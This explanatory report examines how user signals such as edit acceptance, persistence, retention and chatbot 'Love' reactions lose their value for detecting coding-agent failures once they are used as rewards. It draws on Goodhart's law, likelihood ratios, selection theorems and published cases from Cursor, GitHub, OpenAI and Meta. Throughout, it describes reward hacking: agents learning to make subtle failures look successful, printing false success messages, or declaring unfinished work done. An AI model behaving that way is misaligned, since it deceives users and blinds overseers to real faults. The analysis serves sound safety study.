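# Keeping usage signals useful for detecting AI agent failures after they become training targets

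## What usage signals are, and when one stops diagnosing failure

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks with some independence. A coding agent, for instance, reads a project's files, runs commands and edits the code. The company behind the agent seldom knows whether the result was right, but it can see what the user did next. A usage signal is a recorded user action taken as a sign of how good the agent's output was. For example, a developer who keeps the agent's edit probably found it useful, while one who undoes it or complains probably did not. Telemetry is the automatic recording of such signals from a product in use.

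Companies detect agent failures from usage signals, such as users rejecting an edit. Some companies now also train their agents on the same signals, which can make the signals less useful for detecting failures. If an agent is rewarded whenever users accept its work, acceptance will tend to rise, whether the work is better or only looks better. When it only looks better, rejections no longer identify failures as well as they used to, and the company may have no other way of noticing them.

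Coding products supply most of the public evidence, because a code editor can log what becomes of every suggestion.

### How a product records usage signals

GitHub Copilot suggests code while a developer types. According to *Measuring GitHub Copilot’s Impact on Productivity*, its extension logs an event when a suggestion appears and another when the developer accepts it. It also checks whether the accepted text is still in the file after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds, either untouched or with less than a third of it changed. The acceptance rate, which is the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number shown, was 27% in early 2022.

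Someone has to decide what counts as each event. According to GitHub's documentation, its usage metrics count a click on the Copy button as an acceptance, but not copying the same lines with Ctrl+C. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, logs an accept or a reject for its file edits, and Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes another field that records whether the decision came from a user or a configuration setting. An accept that came from a configuration setting doesn't reflect any judgement of the edit, so an analyst who pools it with user decisions will overstate how much users liked the work.

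RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) gives the complete rule for one signal. RLinf is a software framework for training models, and its team adapted an editor plug-in to report on each code suggestion. The plug-in reports accepted=True if the user presses Tab, and accepted=False if the user makes some other edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. It therefore records a rejection when a developer needs fifteen seconds to read a long, correct suggestion, or is interrupted by a phone call. It also records an acceptance when a developer presses Tab to get a rough draft and then rewrites every line.

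### Edit persistence and user retention

Cases like the rewritten draft are one reason products also measure edit persistence, which is whether an accepted edit is still in the code after a set time. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent. Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* describes Cursor's "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports "accepted and retained characters" for Copilot. GitHub adopted that measure after concluding that a heavy focus on acceptance could favour many short, simple suggestions.

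"Retained" in that phrase refers to code, whereas user retention means that a user comes back to the product after a set time. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) defines it for Chai, a platform of entertainment chatbots, as the share of users active on a given day, typically the thirtieth, after their first conversation.

The two measures can easily diverge. A developer may return every morning to a tool whose edits she mostly deletes because her employer pays for it, or drop a tool that works well for her when a cheaper one appears. An editor can check persistence after 30 seconds, but a thirty-day user retention figure takes a month and requires each user to stay on the same version throughout. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) calls user retention a lagging signal that can show that a user was dissatisfied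 but gives no detail about why.

Waiting longer to measure usage doesn't necessarily make the measure more accurate. The Copilot study matched usage data to 2,047 survey responses and found that acceptance rate predicted how productive developers felt better than any of the persistence measures did. The correlation was only 0.24, which accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in perceived productivity between developers. It also doesn't show whether the code worked.

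### Finding failures

Usage signals are first of all a way to find sessions that deserve a look. Explicit ratings work badly for this because hardly anyone gives them. Nam and colleagues studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google's own editor, covering 372 developers and about 36,000 turns (messages from the developer). Developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns. The researchers then had a language model classify the tone of each follow-up message, assuming that a frustrated message reflects on the answer before it, and got a positive or negative reading on about 8%. Two of the researchers also labelled a random sample by hand, and the automatic label agreed with the human one in 75% of cases, and in 85% of the negative ones.

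At Cursor, Heule and Katz similarly have a language model read users' replies to the agent's first output. A user who moves on to the next feature counts as satisfied, and one who pastes in an error trace does not.

There is some evidence that real faults prompt such complaints. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) reports a manual inspection of 20 low-rated sessions, in which users often became frustrated after spending several turns trying to recover from a concrete failure by the agent. Unrated sessions showed similar failures, so a user's silence is poor evidence that the work succeeded.

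In the autumn of 2025, users complained publicly that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had got worse, although the team saw no immediate evidence of this in its top-line product metrics. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team used user feedback and retention data to investigate. The team extended the product's feedback command so that engineers could trace a report to the conversation and the hardware that had run it, and was soon triaging more than 100 issues a day. It also trained models to relate hourly user retention to features of each request, such as software version, time of day and hardware. Tests had found slight performance problems on some older machines, the retention analysis gave this finding some support, and the team removed the machines. Another fault made the agent switch languages mid-sentence. It affected less than 0.25% of sessions, so it would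 barely have changed an average over all sessions.

All of this depends on users recognising failures. Nam and colleagues caution that their scores reflect perception and not correctness, since a user can be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with a plausible one that is subtly wrong. Users don't complain about wrong answers that please them, so searching through complaints won't find those failures.

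### Training and choosing the next version

The second job is to improve the agent. Four terms are needed here.

The policy is the agent's current way of choosing outputs. It determines how likely the agent is to produce one edit or another, given the code and the request. Each new model version is a new policy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as a process in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the developers rate them according to a set of reward signals, and training makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. A usage signal that is used in this process is a rewarded signal.

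Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simple version of such a reward for the model that suggests code in Cursor. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, then the expected reward for showing it is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

This is positive when *p*, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%, so a policy that maximises the reward will show a suggestion only then. In this simple version of the reward, correctness matters to the policy only to the extent that it changes *p*, and anything else that changes *p* matters just as much. Cursor's real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how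 Cursor has since applied a similar method to Composer, its coding agent.

A reward model is trained to predict a signal or a preference, so its score can stand in for a user's reaction before any user has reacted. Irvine and colleagues built one for Chai. They labelled past chatbot replies as engaging if, for example, the user went on writing afterwards, and trained a model to predict that label. In one set of trials, the chatbot drafted four candidate replies each time and sent the one with the highest score. This changed the policy without retraining the chatbot, because it changed which replies users saw. The best version raised average conversation length by up to 70% and user retention by more than 30%. For an entertainment product, longer conversations and higher retention may be close to the goal. With a coding agent, a longer conversation may mean that the first answer was wrong.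 In the Google logs, conversations with negative sentiment ran to about ten turns, compared with about four for neutral ones.

An A/B test randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares the results. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the versions. GitHub runs these tests on Copilot's next edit suggestions, which propose the developer's next change. The tests compare how often Copilot shows a suggestion, how often developers accept one and how often they hide one. The May release raised the acceptance rate by 23.2% and lowered the rate of showing suggestions by 18.8%. If both figures are relative changes, they almost exactly cancel out (1.232 × 0.812 ≈ 1.00), and developers accepted about as many suggestions as before. They benefited by having fewer bad ones to look at, but from the acceptance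 rate alone it would have seemed that they were accepting more suggestions.

Randomisation establishes that a version caused a signal to rise, but not that the signal means the same thing in both groups. If users of the new version accept more bad edits, the company will correctly measure higher acceptance and attribute it to the new version.

The choice between versions also exerts pressure of its own. GitHub tried nearly thirty candidate models over one summer before one did well enough to replace the version in use. A company that keeps whichever candidate scores best on acceptance is selecting for acceptance, even if no candidate ever trained on it. For this reason a held-out measure, meaning a measure of quality kept apart from the optimisation, has to stay out of both the training and the choice between versions. The RLinf design uses acceptance in both places: acceptance is the reward,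 and an A/B test on the acceptance rate then decides whether the new model goes into production. (The reported experiment had too few real users for this, so a language model's scores took their place.)

The same click is now often used both to diagnose failures and to train models. OpenAI observed that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", and in April 2025 it added thumbs ratings to the reward signals for a GPT-4o update. Nam and colleagues recommend their sentiment scores both for error analysis and for selecting training data. GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from 24 April 2026 it would train models on interaction data from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opt out. These data include users' thumbs ratings and the outputs they accepted or modified. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt. As evidence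 that the approach works, GitHub cites earlier training on data from Microsoft employees, after which acceptance rates rose in several programming languages. That rise would be expected whether the suggestions had improved or had only become easier to accept.

### What diagnostic value means

The diagnostic value of a signal is how well it separates successful from failed work under the current policy. Work is successful if it did what the user needed, and someone has to determine this without relying on the signal. For example, a reviewer could read the code or run tests that the agent never saw.

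Medicine has a standard measure for this. The likelihood ratio of a test result, in the definition of *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information*, is how many times more likely a person with the disease is to get that result than a person without it. For an agent, failure takes the place of the disease and the user's rejection takes the place of the positive test:

likelihood ratio of a rejection = (share of failures that users reject) ÷ (share of successes that users reject).

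*Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* describes a result with a likelihood ratio of 1 as uninformative. Users would then reject good and bad work equally often, so a rejection would be no reason to suspect a failure. The further the ratio is above 1, the more a rejection should raise suspicion. By Bayes's theorem, the odds that a session failed, given that the user rejected the result, are the odds before the rejection multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

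The phrase "under the policy now running" matters because an agent trained on acceptance changes in response to it. A laboratory, by contrast, can measure a blood test's accuracy once and use the figure for years, since in most cases the disease does not change in response to the test. A ratio measured under last month's policy applies only to that policy, and the next version may produce different kinds of failure that users find easier or harder to recognise.

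### A worked example

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 sessions and 200 of them fail. Users accept the result in 80% of the successful sessions and 40% of the failed ones. They accept 640 successes and 80 failures, so the overall acceptance rate is 72%. Users reject 60% of failures and 20% of successes, so a rejection is three times as likely after a failure as after a success, which is a likelihood ratio of 3.

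The company then trains a new version, and acceptance rises to 78%. This could happen in two ways. In case A, the agent has improved, so only 50 sessions fail, and users accept successes and failures at the same rates as before. In case B, the agent fails as often as before, but users now accept 70% of its failures.

| | Before | Case A: fewer failures | Case B: more failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
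| Failed sessions | 200 | 50 | 200 |
| Accepted successes | 640 | 760 | 640 |
| Accepted failures | 80 | 20 | 140 |
| Rejected successes | 160 | 190 | 160 |
| Rejected failures | 120 | 30 | 60 |
| Acceptance | 72% | 78% | 78% |
| Likelihood ratio of a rejection | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Share of rejections that are failures | 43% | 14% | 27% |

The company's telemetry shows 780 acceptances and 220 rejections in both cases. No analysis of those totals can distinguish the cases, because they differ in how the failures are divided between accepted and rejected sessions, and the log doesn't record which sessions actually failed. The difference matters to anyone looking for failures, since 20 go unnoticed among the accepted sessions in case A and 140 in case B, compared with 80 before the update.

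The likelihood ratio does distinguish the two cases. It stays at 3 in case A, where a rejection is as good a sign of failure as before, and halves in case B. Case B is the pattern to expect from Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The share of rejected sessions that really failed depends on how common failures are as well as on how well users spot them, so checking a batch of rejections can't show on its own whether the signal has got worse. Before the update, that share was 43%. It falls in both cases, and it falls further in case A, where nothing is wrong with the signal. *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* gives a similar example from medicine, a screening test for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a group where 84 people in 1,000 have the condition. The test catches 79% of them, but 188 of its 254 positive results are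 false because healthy people are so much more numerous. If the condition were rarer, a larger share of the positives would be false, even with the same test. Likewise, a team that finds a smaller share of real failures among its rejections may have a signal that training has damaged, or it may just have fewer failures. To compute the likelihood ratio, it must also check some of the sessions that users accepted.

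The level of a signal is also a poor guide because it moves when neither the agent nor its failures have changed. During the four weeks of the Copilot study, the model and its prompts stayed the same, but users in the United States accepted 21.2% of suggestions during working hours, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 23.5% at weekends. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) cites evidence that latency, the wait before a suggestion appears, affects whether users accept it. In a study of Cursor users, acceptance of the agent's edits rose by about 6% with each standard deviation of experience, and the study's summary attributes acceptance partly to each user's own threshold for applying generated code. If users lower that threshold out of carelessness, the result is case B, even if the agent hasn't changed.

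A signal loses diagnostic value when its likelihood ratio moves towards 1. Noise is a different and easier problem, because more data reduces it. With 1,000 sessions, an acceptance rate of 72% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a rise of six points is unlikely to be chance. With 100,000 sessions, the standard error falls to 0.14 points. More data makes the 78% more precise but doesn't change the likelihood ratio, which would still be 1.5 after a million sessions of case B. Users also make mistakes, rejecting good work when distracted and accepting bad work in a hurry, and this pulls the ratio towards 1. But if they make these mistakes equally often from one version to the next, the ratio stays the same, and a team can still use a weak signal by pooling many sessions.

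Real data leave the same ambiguity as the example. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. When human and agent wrote the code together, 55.9% of what the agent produced ended up in the developer's commits, the saved versions of the project. When the agent wrote practically all the code, a style known as vibe coding, the figure was 65.0%. *SWE-chat* does not conclude that the vibe-coded work was better, since users may equally have scrutinised it less. A measure that does not depend on users' approval points towards less scrutiny. A static-analysis tool, which scans code for known types of flaw, found about 3.2 times as many new security vulnerabilities per committed line in the vibe-coded sessions as in the shared ones. Users therefore kept a larger share of the agent's code in the sessions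 where the committed code was less secure, although security is only one aspect of quality and the two groups may have worked on different tasks.

Case A assumes that users accept the same share of failures after the agent improves, but a real improvement may change that share. Suppose that 100 of the original 200 failures were blatant and users accepted 10% of them, while the other 100 were subtle and users accepted 70%, which gives the example's average of 40%. If the new version removes all the blatant failures and half of the subtle ones, only 50 failures remain, as in case A. But users accept 70% of them, so the likelihood ratio of a rejection drops to 1.5, as in case B. The agent is much better and nobody has gamed the signal, but rejections are weaker evidence of failure than they were, and a team that still relies on them will miss most of the remaining failures.

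## Why optimizing a measure weakens it: Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Economists and social scientists described how rewarding a measure weakens it long before developers trained AI agents on user clicks. The best-known statements come from Charles Goodhart in 1975, Donald Campbell in 1976 and Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Each describes a different kind of damage, though people often quote the three as a single law.

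### What Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern wrote

In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries began setting targets for the amount of money in the economy to control inflation. Of the several measures of money, each country chose the one that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and those the banks had targeted seemed to have broken down worst. Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". According to Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart*, the sentence appeared in a paper on British monetary management that the Reserve Bank of Australia published that year.

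In his own account of the episode, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the sentence a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The regularity that collapsed had let the banks infer inflation from the money supply. A company that infers agent failures from user rejections relies on the same kind of regularity. Goodhart also points out that authorities want to show they have met their targets, so they may ignore manipulation of the figures by the people they regulate. A company that has advertised a rising acceptance rate has a similar reason to avoid examining closely what users are accepting.

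Campbell, a social psychologist who worked on how to evaluate public programmes, proposed two "pessimistic laws" in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He argued that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor.

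His example of the police shows the difference between the two. Some American cities judged their police by the clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Officers could raise it by not recording a complaint until they had solved the crime, which corrupted only the indicator. They could also raise it through plea bargaining, in which a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. In those cases, the pursuit of a higher rate corrupted justice itself. For a coding agent, the first kind of damage would be that acceptance no longer tracks good edits. The second would be that the edits get worse, or that developers lose the habit of reading them.

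Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In one example, people trusted Chicago's census more than its vote counts, even though the vote had far more elaborate safeguards. Campbell thought they were right to, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census. If he was right, the stakes attached to a number may affect its accuracy more than the safeguards do.

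Campbell also suggested that researchers study how people had uncovered corruption in the past and build the same features into new institutions. In one school programme, an outside evaluator had discovered that contractors were teaching pupils the answers to the test that determined the contractors' pay, and in a later one a teachers' union acted as the watchdog. He also recommended studying indicators that seemed to resist distortion, such as the census and the cost-of-living index. He assumed that using several imperfect indicators together would help, but noted that an earlier writer on performance measures doubted this. The doubt is reasonable for usage signals, because acceptance, edit persistence and user retention all depend on what users notice, so a fault that nobody notices will not lower any of them.

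The anthropologist Strathern wrote the best-known version in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She took the idea from the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, who had called it Goodhart's law. Her example was the 2.1, the second-highest British degree grade. The more everyone expects students to get one, she wrote, "the poorer it becomes as a discriminator of individual performances".

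Of the three statements, this one comes closest to describing a loss of diagnostic value, which can happen without anyone cheating. If nearly every student gets a 2.1, an employer learns little from one. Similarly, if users accept 97% of everything an agent does, an acceptance is weak evidence that the work succeeded. A rejection could still be strong evidence of failure if users reject only bad work.

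### The argument, premise by premise

One argument can support all three statements. The measure differs from the goal, and the optimizer can widen that difference more easily than it can advance the goal. An optimizer rewarded only for the measure will therefore raise it mainly by widening the difference. For a company with an AI agent, the optimizer is the training process and the team that chooses between versions.

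Usage signals almost certainly differ from the goal, because users click on what they can see, while the goal is work that does what they needed. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that some gap is unavoidable in general-purpose AI. Developers can't write down everything they want as a formal objective. Even if they could, limits on the model, data and computing power would prevent the result from satisfying that objective exactly. The gap is tiny in some narrow tasks. For example, a program that checks formal proofs measures almost exactly what its users want, at least if they have stated the theorem correctly. A gap is also not necessarily harmful. If users overrated every edit by the same amount, their ratings would still rank the edits correctly.

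Whether an optimizer can change the difference between a usage signal and an agent's actual performance depends on the source of that difference. An agent can't affect the phone call that interrupts a developer and makes the editor log a rejection, but it chooses how long an edit is, how confidently to describe it, and whether an error produces a visible warning. Reinforcement learning makes whatever preceded an acceptance more likely, so the agent can learn to mislead users without intending to. Errors in the signal that the agent can't influence can still affect which version is selected. A version that happened to be tested by generous users will score well and may be chosen for that reason.

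Early in training, advancing the goal is often at least as easy as raising the measure without advancing it. If an agent's code doesn't compile, the easiest way to win more acceptances is probably to write code that does. This can change once training has made the easy improvements. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that users accept 80% of successes, 70% of subtle failures and 10% of blatant ones. Turning a blatant failure into a success raises its chance of acceptance by 70 percentage points, and turning it into a subtle failure raises it by 60. Because these gains are so close, training will tend to favour disguising the fault if that is much easier to learn than repairing it. Repairing a subtle failure adds only 10 points, so training puts little pressure on the agent to do it.

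Campbell's survey of Soviet industry describes a nail factory that made its largest nails when planners judged it by the weight of its output and its smallest when they counted the nails. Either was easier than making the mixture of nails that people needed.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, observe that people have interpreted Goodhart's sentence so widely that its meaning may have become ambiguous. They distinguish four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

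In the regressional variant, selecting for a high measure also selects for errors that raise it. Suppose a company tries thirty equally good candidate models, each with a true acceptance rate of 72%, on 1,000 sessions apiece. Chance alone will typically lift the best of the thirty to about 75%, and that model will drop back to about 72% after release. A larger trial would reduce this luck, but it wouldn't remove a lasting advantage unrelated to quality, such as a pleasant tone. This variant may explain part of Goodhart's own evidence. Each country chose the measure of money that had fitted best until then, and the best of several past fits is usually partly luck, so the fit might have weakened somewhat even without targets.

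In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds over an ordinary range of values fails outside it. Among ordinary edits, persistence is a reasonable sign of quality, because developers tend to delete code that gives them trouble. But the code that persists longest may be code that nobody has looked at since it was written, such as an unused function in a long generated file. An agent trained towards perfect persistence might write a lot of such code. This would be hard to predict from past logs, because they would contain few such edits.

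In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, the measure correlates with the goal but doesn't influence it. In the Google logs described earlier, conversations with a negative tone were longer, probably because users have to keep asking for repairs after a failure. If a company rewarded short conversations, its agent might learn to say the job was finished when it wasn't. Users would give up sooner, and the failures would remain. To expose the mistake, the company could shorten some conversations at random and check whether the work in them was any better.

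The adversarial variant involves someone with a different goal who exploits the measure. If an employer tracks how much of the agent's code each developer accepts, developers who want to look enthusiastic might accept everything. The signal would then reflect their guesses about what their manager wants. A trained agent can also exploit the measure, without anyone planning it. If it writes code that catches every error and prints a success message, users may accept work that they would have rejected after seeing it crash. This variant is the most troublesome for failure detection because the failures come to look like successes.

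### Selection alone: a worked case

Selection alone can weaken a measure while the work really improves. The simplest case has a large pool of candidates, which could be draft edits or whole model versions. Each has a quality *Q* and gets a score

*M* = *Q* + *E*,

where *E* is an error independent of quality. Both *Q* and *E* follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation between score and quality is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

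If we keep only the 1% of candidates with the highest scores, the cutoff is 3.29 and the average score is 3.77. Quality and error contribute equally to the score, so their averages each rise by about 1.9 standard deviations. The gain in quality is large, but among the remaining candidates the correlation between score and quality is only about 0.30. Their scores have a standard deviation of just 0.44, while their quality still varies with a standard deviation of 0.74, so the score can't account for much of the variation in quality.

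| Share of candidates kept | Average quality | Correlation of score with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 10% | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| 0.1% | 2.38 | 0.25 |

The likelihood ratio also falls. A candidate counts as a failure if its quality is below the original average, so half of the pool fails at first. With these distributions, a candidate's chance of being a failure equals the share of the pool that scores higher. In the full pool, 75% of candidates in the lower half by score are failures, compared with 25% in the upper half, so a failure is three times as likely as a success to score in the lower half.

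Among the top 1% of candidates, the lower-scoring half fail 0.75% of the time and the upper half 0.25%. The lower half still contains three-quarters of the failures, but it now also contains about half of the successes, so the likelihood ratio of a score in the lower half is only 1.5. The overall failure rate has fallen from 50% to 0.5%, which is much better for users. But the few remaining failures are hard to find by score, because each one's score was inflated by an error of more than 3.29 standard deviations.

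### When more optimization stops helping

In the worked case, stricter selection always raises quality. This result depends on the tails of the error distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size increases. Under a normal distribution, the probability falls so fast that errors of ten standard deviations practically never happen. It falls much more slowly under a power law, so huge errors are rare but do occur.

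In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) assumed, as above, that the score is the goal plus an error. In most of their theorems, the error is independent of the goal. For several combinations of goal and error tails, they proved how the correlation between score and goal among the selected candidates changes as selection becomes stricter. They call Goodhart's law weak when this correlation goes to about zero, which makes further optimization useless, and strong when it becomes negative, which makes further optimization harmful.

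When quality and error are both normally distributed, they found only a very weak effect, since the correlation between score and quality goes to zero extremely slowly as the bar for selection rises. They then limited quality to values between 0 and 1 and gave the error an exponential distribution, which has a somewhat heavier tail than the normal. Once the bar is high enough, the correlation is exactly zero and average quality stops rising. This happens because an exponential error that exceeds a threshold does so by the same amount on average, however high the threshold is. A good candidate needs less luck than a bad one to clear the bar, but good and bad candidates that clear it have the same average score.

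With a power-law error, the scores become misleading. Suppose that the error's probability density falls with the fourth power of its size, and that the pass mark is 10. A worthless candidate, with quality 0, needs an error of at least 10 to pass. Errors above 10 average 15, so its average passing score is 15. A perfect candidate, with quality 1, needs an error of only 9. Errors above 9 average 13.5, so its average passing score is 14.5. Among candidates that pass, the worthless ones score higher on average than the perfect ones, so low scores are the wrong place to look for failures.

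Average quality suffers too. At a pass mark of 10, a perfect candidate is 1.37 times as likely to pass as a worthless one, but at a pass mark of 100 it is only 1.03 times as likely, so passing is almost entirely a matter of luck. As selection gets stricter, average quality therefore rises at first and then falls back to what a random choice from the pool would give, but no lower.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough rule from such results. If the error may have a heavy tail and the measure's correlation with the goal is 0.99, keeping less than about the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive. Keeping the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But with normally distributed errors, keeping the top 1% worked well at a correlation of 0.71.

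Optimization can also make a measure better. When quality follows a power law, a pool might contain a few candidates that are vastly better than the rest. If the error has a thinner tail than quality does, an extremely high score then almost always means extremely high quality, and the correlation between score and quality rises towards 1.

These results change if the error depends on quality, for example when bad work tends to look better than it is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but a heavier tail where quality is worse. The average quality of the selected work then falls without limit as selection becomes stricter.

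*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines this question of dependence and redefines the terms. Goodhart's law is benign when the correlation goes to zero but quality still rises to its maximum. It is weak when average quality stays below its maximum however strict the selection, and strong when average quality falls to its minimum. By these definitions, the power-law case with limited quality is weak, although the 2024 paper counted it as strong.

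| Quality | Error | As selection becomes stricter | Form (2025 definitions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Quality keeps rising; correlation slowly goes to zero | Benign |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Quality levels off | Weak |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Quality rises, then falls back to the pool's average | Weak |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Correlation rises towards 1 | None |
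| Exponential | Power law, larger where quality is low | Quality falls to its minimum | Strong |

Majka and El-Mhamdi proved that the normal case stays benign when quality and error depend on each other, provided that quality varies more than the error does. In their example of the strong form, shown in the last row of the table, the largest errors occur where quality is lowest, so selecting for a high score mostly selects for bad work. A lighter tail in this example makes quality fall faster, the opposite of what the results for independent errors would suggest. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing both the tail of the error and which candidates have the large errors.

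### Why the laws are tendencies

Goodhart wrote only that regularities "tend" to collapse, and the limits of the theorems are a reason to keep that qualification. The theorems describe selection from a fixed pool, and most of them concern the limit in which selection becomes infinitely strict. Real selection is often mild. The Chai chatbot, for example, sent the best of four drafts. Even at the top 1%, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's approximation for the normal case overstates the correlation, giving 0.44 instead of the exact 0.30. Training also changes the pool. After enough reinforcement learning, an agent may routinely produce edits that the original version would almost never have written. Users may change as well, for instance by checking less once they trust the agent.

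El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated one case of this kind, in which a recommendation algorithm gradually shifts its user's tastes towards whatever it shows. The measure came from a model of the user that underestimated this shift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal were strongly correlated (0.8), but the candidate with the best measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best available score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't offer this very simple simulation as proof that the same thing happens in practice.

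Nobody has established how heavy-tailed the errors in usage signals are. An acceptance rate can't exceed 100%, but it could still have extreme errors. The error is the measure minus the goal, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that the goal may have a heavy tail on its bad side. If a user accepts an edit that later deletes a company's database, the measure records one ordinary acceptance, and the error is enormous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this part of their discussion speculative, because the error then depends on the quality of the work and most of their theorems don't apply.

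Maier and colleagues go further and argue that the strong form is plausibly the default under strong optimization. They reason that the conditions for a better outcome are narrow and that nobody has shown that real systems meet them. This is a good reason not to assume safety, but not knowing how an error is distributed doesn't make the worst distribution likely. Their other claim, that developers can't locate the breaking point in advance, has more support. Heavy tails show up only in rare cases, so an ordinary sample of logs may include none of those cases. Watching the measure doesn't help either, because in the power-law case the average score of the selected candidates keeps rising after their average quality has begun to fall.

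## What happened when user signals were used as rewards

Meta, Cursor and OpenAI have each published an account of rewarding a deployed model for its users' reactions. All three companies saw users react better but also got behaviour they didn't want. For failure detection, the important detail is how each company noticed the unwanted behaviour, because the rewarded signals can't be used to find a fault that shows up only outside them.

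### Meta's training on "Love" reactions

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press on a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe training the chatbot to earn more of these reactions.

Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of replies. Han and colleagues chose hearts anyway because they had a stronger positive correlation with user retention than thumbs-up ratings did. They measured retention as activity between 8 and 14 days after a user's first active day. The analysis adjusted for how many prompts each person wrote on that first day, but cheerful people might still be more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

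The team collected a million examples, oversampling the rare hearts until they made up 10% of the data. It then trained a small language model to predict, from the conversation so far and the latest reply, whether the user would give that reply a heart. This reward model scored a reply that had received a heart higher than one that hadn't about 85% of the time.

To see whether the reward model could also compare whole chatbots, the team had ten earlier versions answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged each version's predicted scores. The averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts in Meta's live A/B tests of those versions. Han and colleagues therefore recommend checking the score before a release, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. But Meta hadn't trained any of the ten versions directly on hearts, so the correlation couldn't show what would happen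 once it did.

A company that trains on predicted hearts needs the predictions to match what users do, and users' behavior to reflect how good the replies are. To test both conditions, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a larger model with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, varying only the weight on hearts. Meta then randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

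| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average predicted score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Hearts from live users, against baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare. A million prompts yield only about 1,000 at the baseline rate, compared with roughly 1,100 and 1,280 for the other two versions. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's increase runs from +0.7% to +19%. The true uncertainty is probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may write many. The 28% increase is very unlikely to be due to chance.

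The predicted score rose by 18% and 33%, and the live rate rose by 10% and 28%, so the predictions were correct about the direction of the change and the order of the versions.

The relation between hearts and quality was less stable. Han and colleagues had generally found that predicted hearts and helpfulness were correlated, but helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts increased, by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness score has no natural zero. If the scores are on their original scale, a gap of 0.25 is a noticeable but limited loss, meaning that the expert annotators would prefer the baseline reply to the aggressive one about 56% of the time.

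The helpfulness score in the table comes from a second reward model, which had a weight of 0.7 in training all three versions. The score therefore fell even though training rewarded raising it, and it may overstate how helpful all three versions are. Han and colleagues explain the fall as a trade-off, in which optimizing for hearts leaves less room to improve everything else. If so, the score could have fallen without users preferring unhelpful replies. But a team that tracked only hearts would still have picked the least helpful of the three versions.

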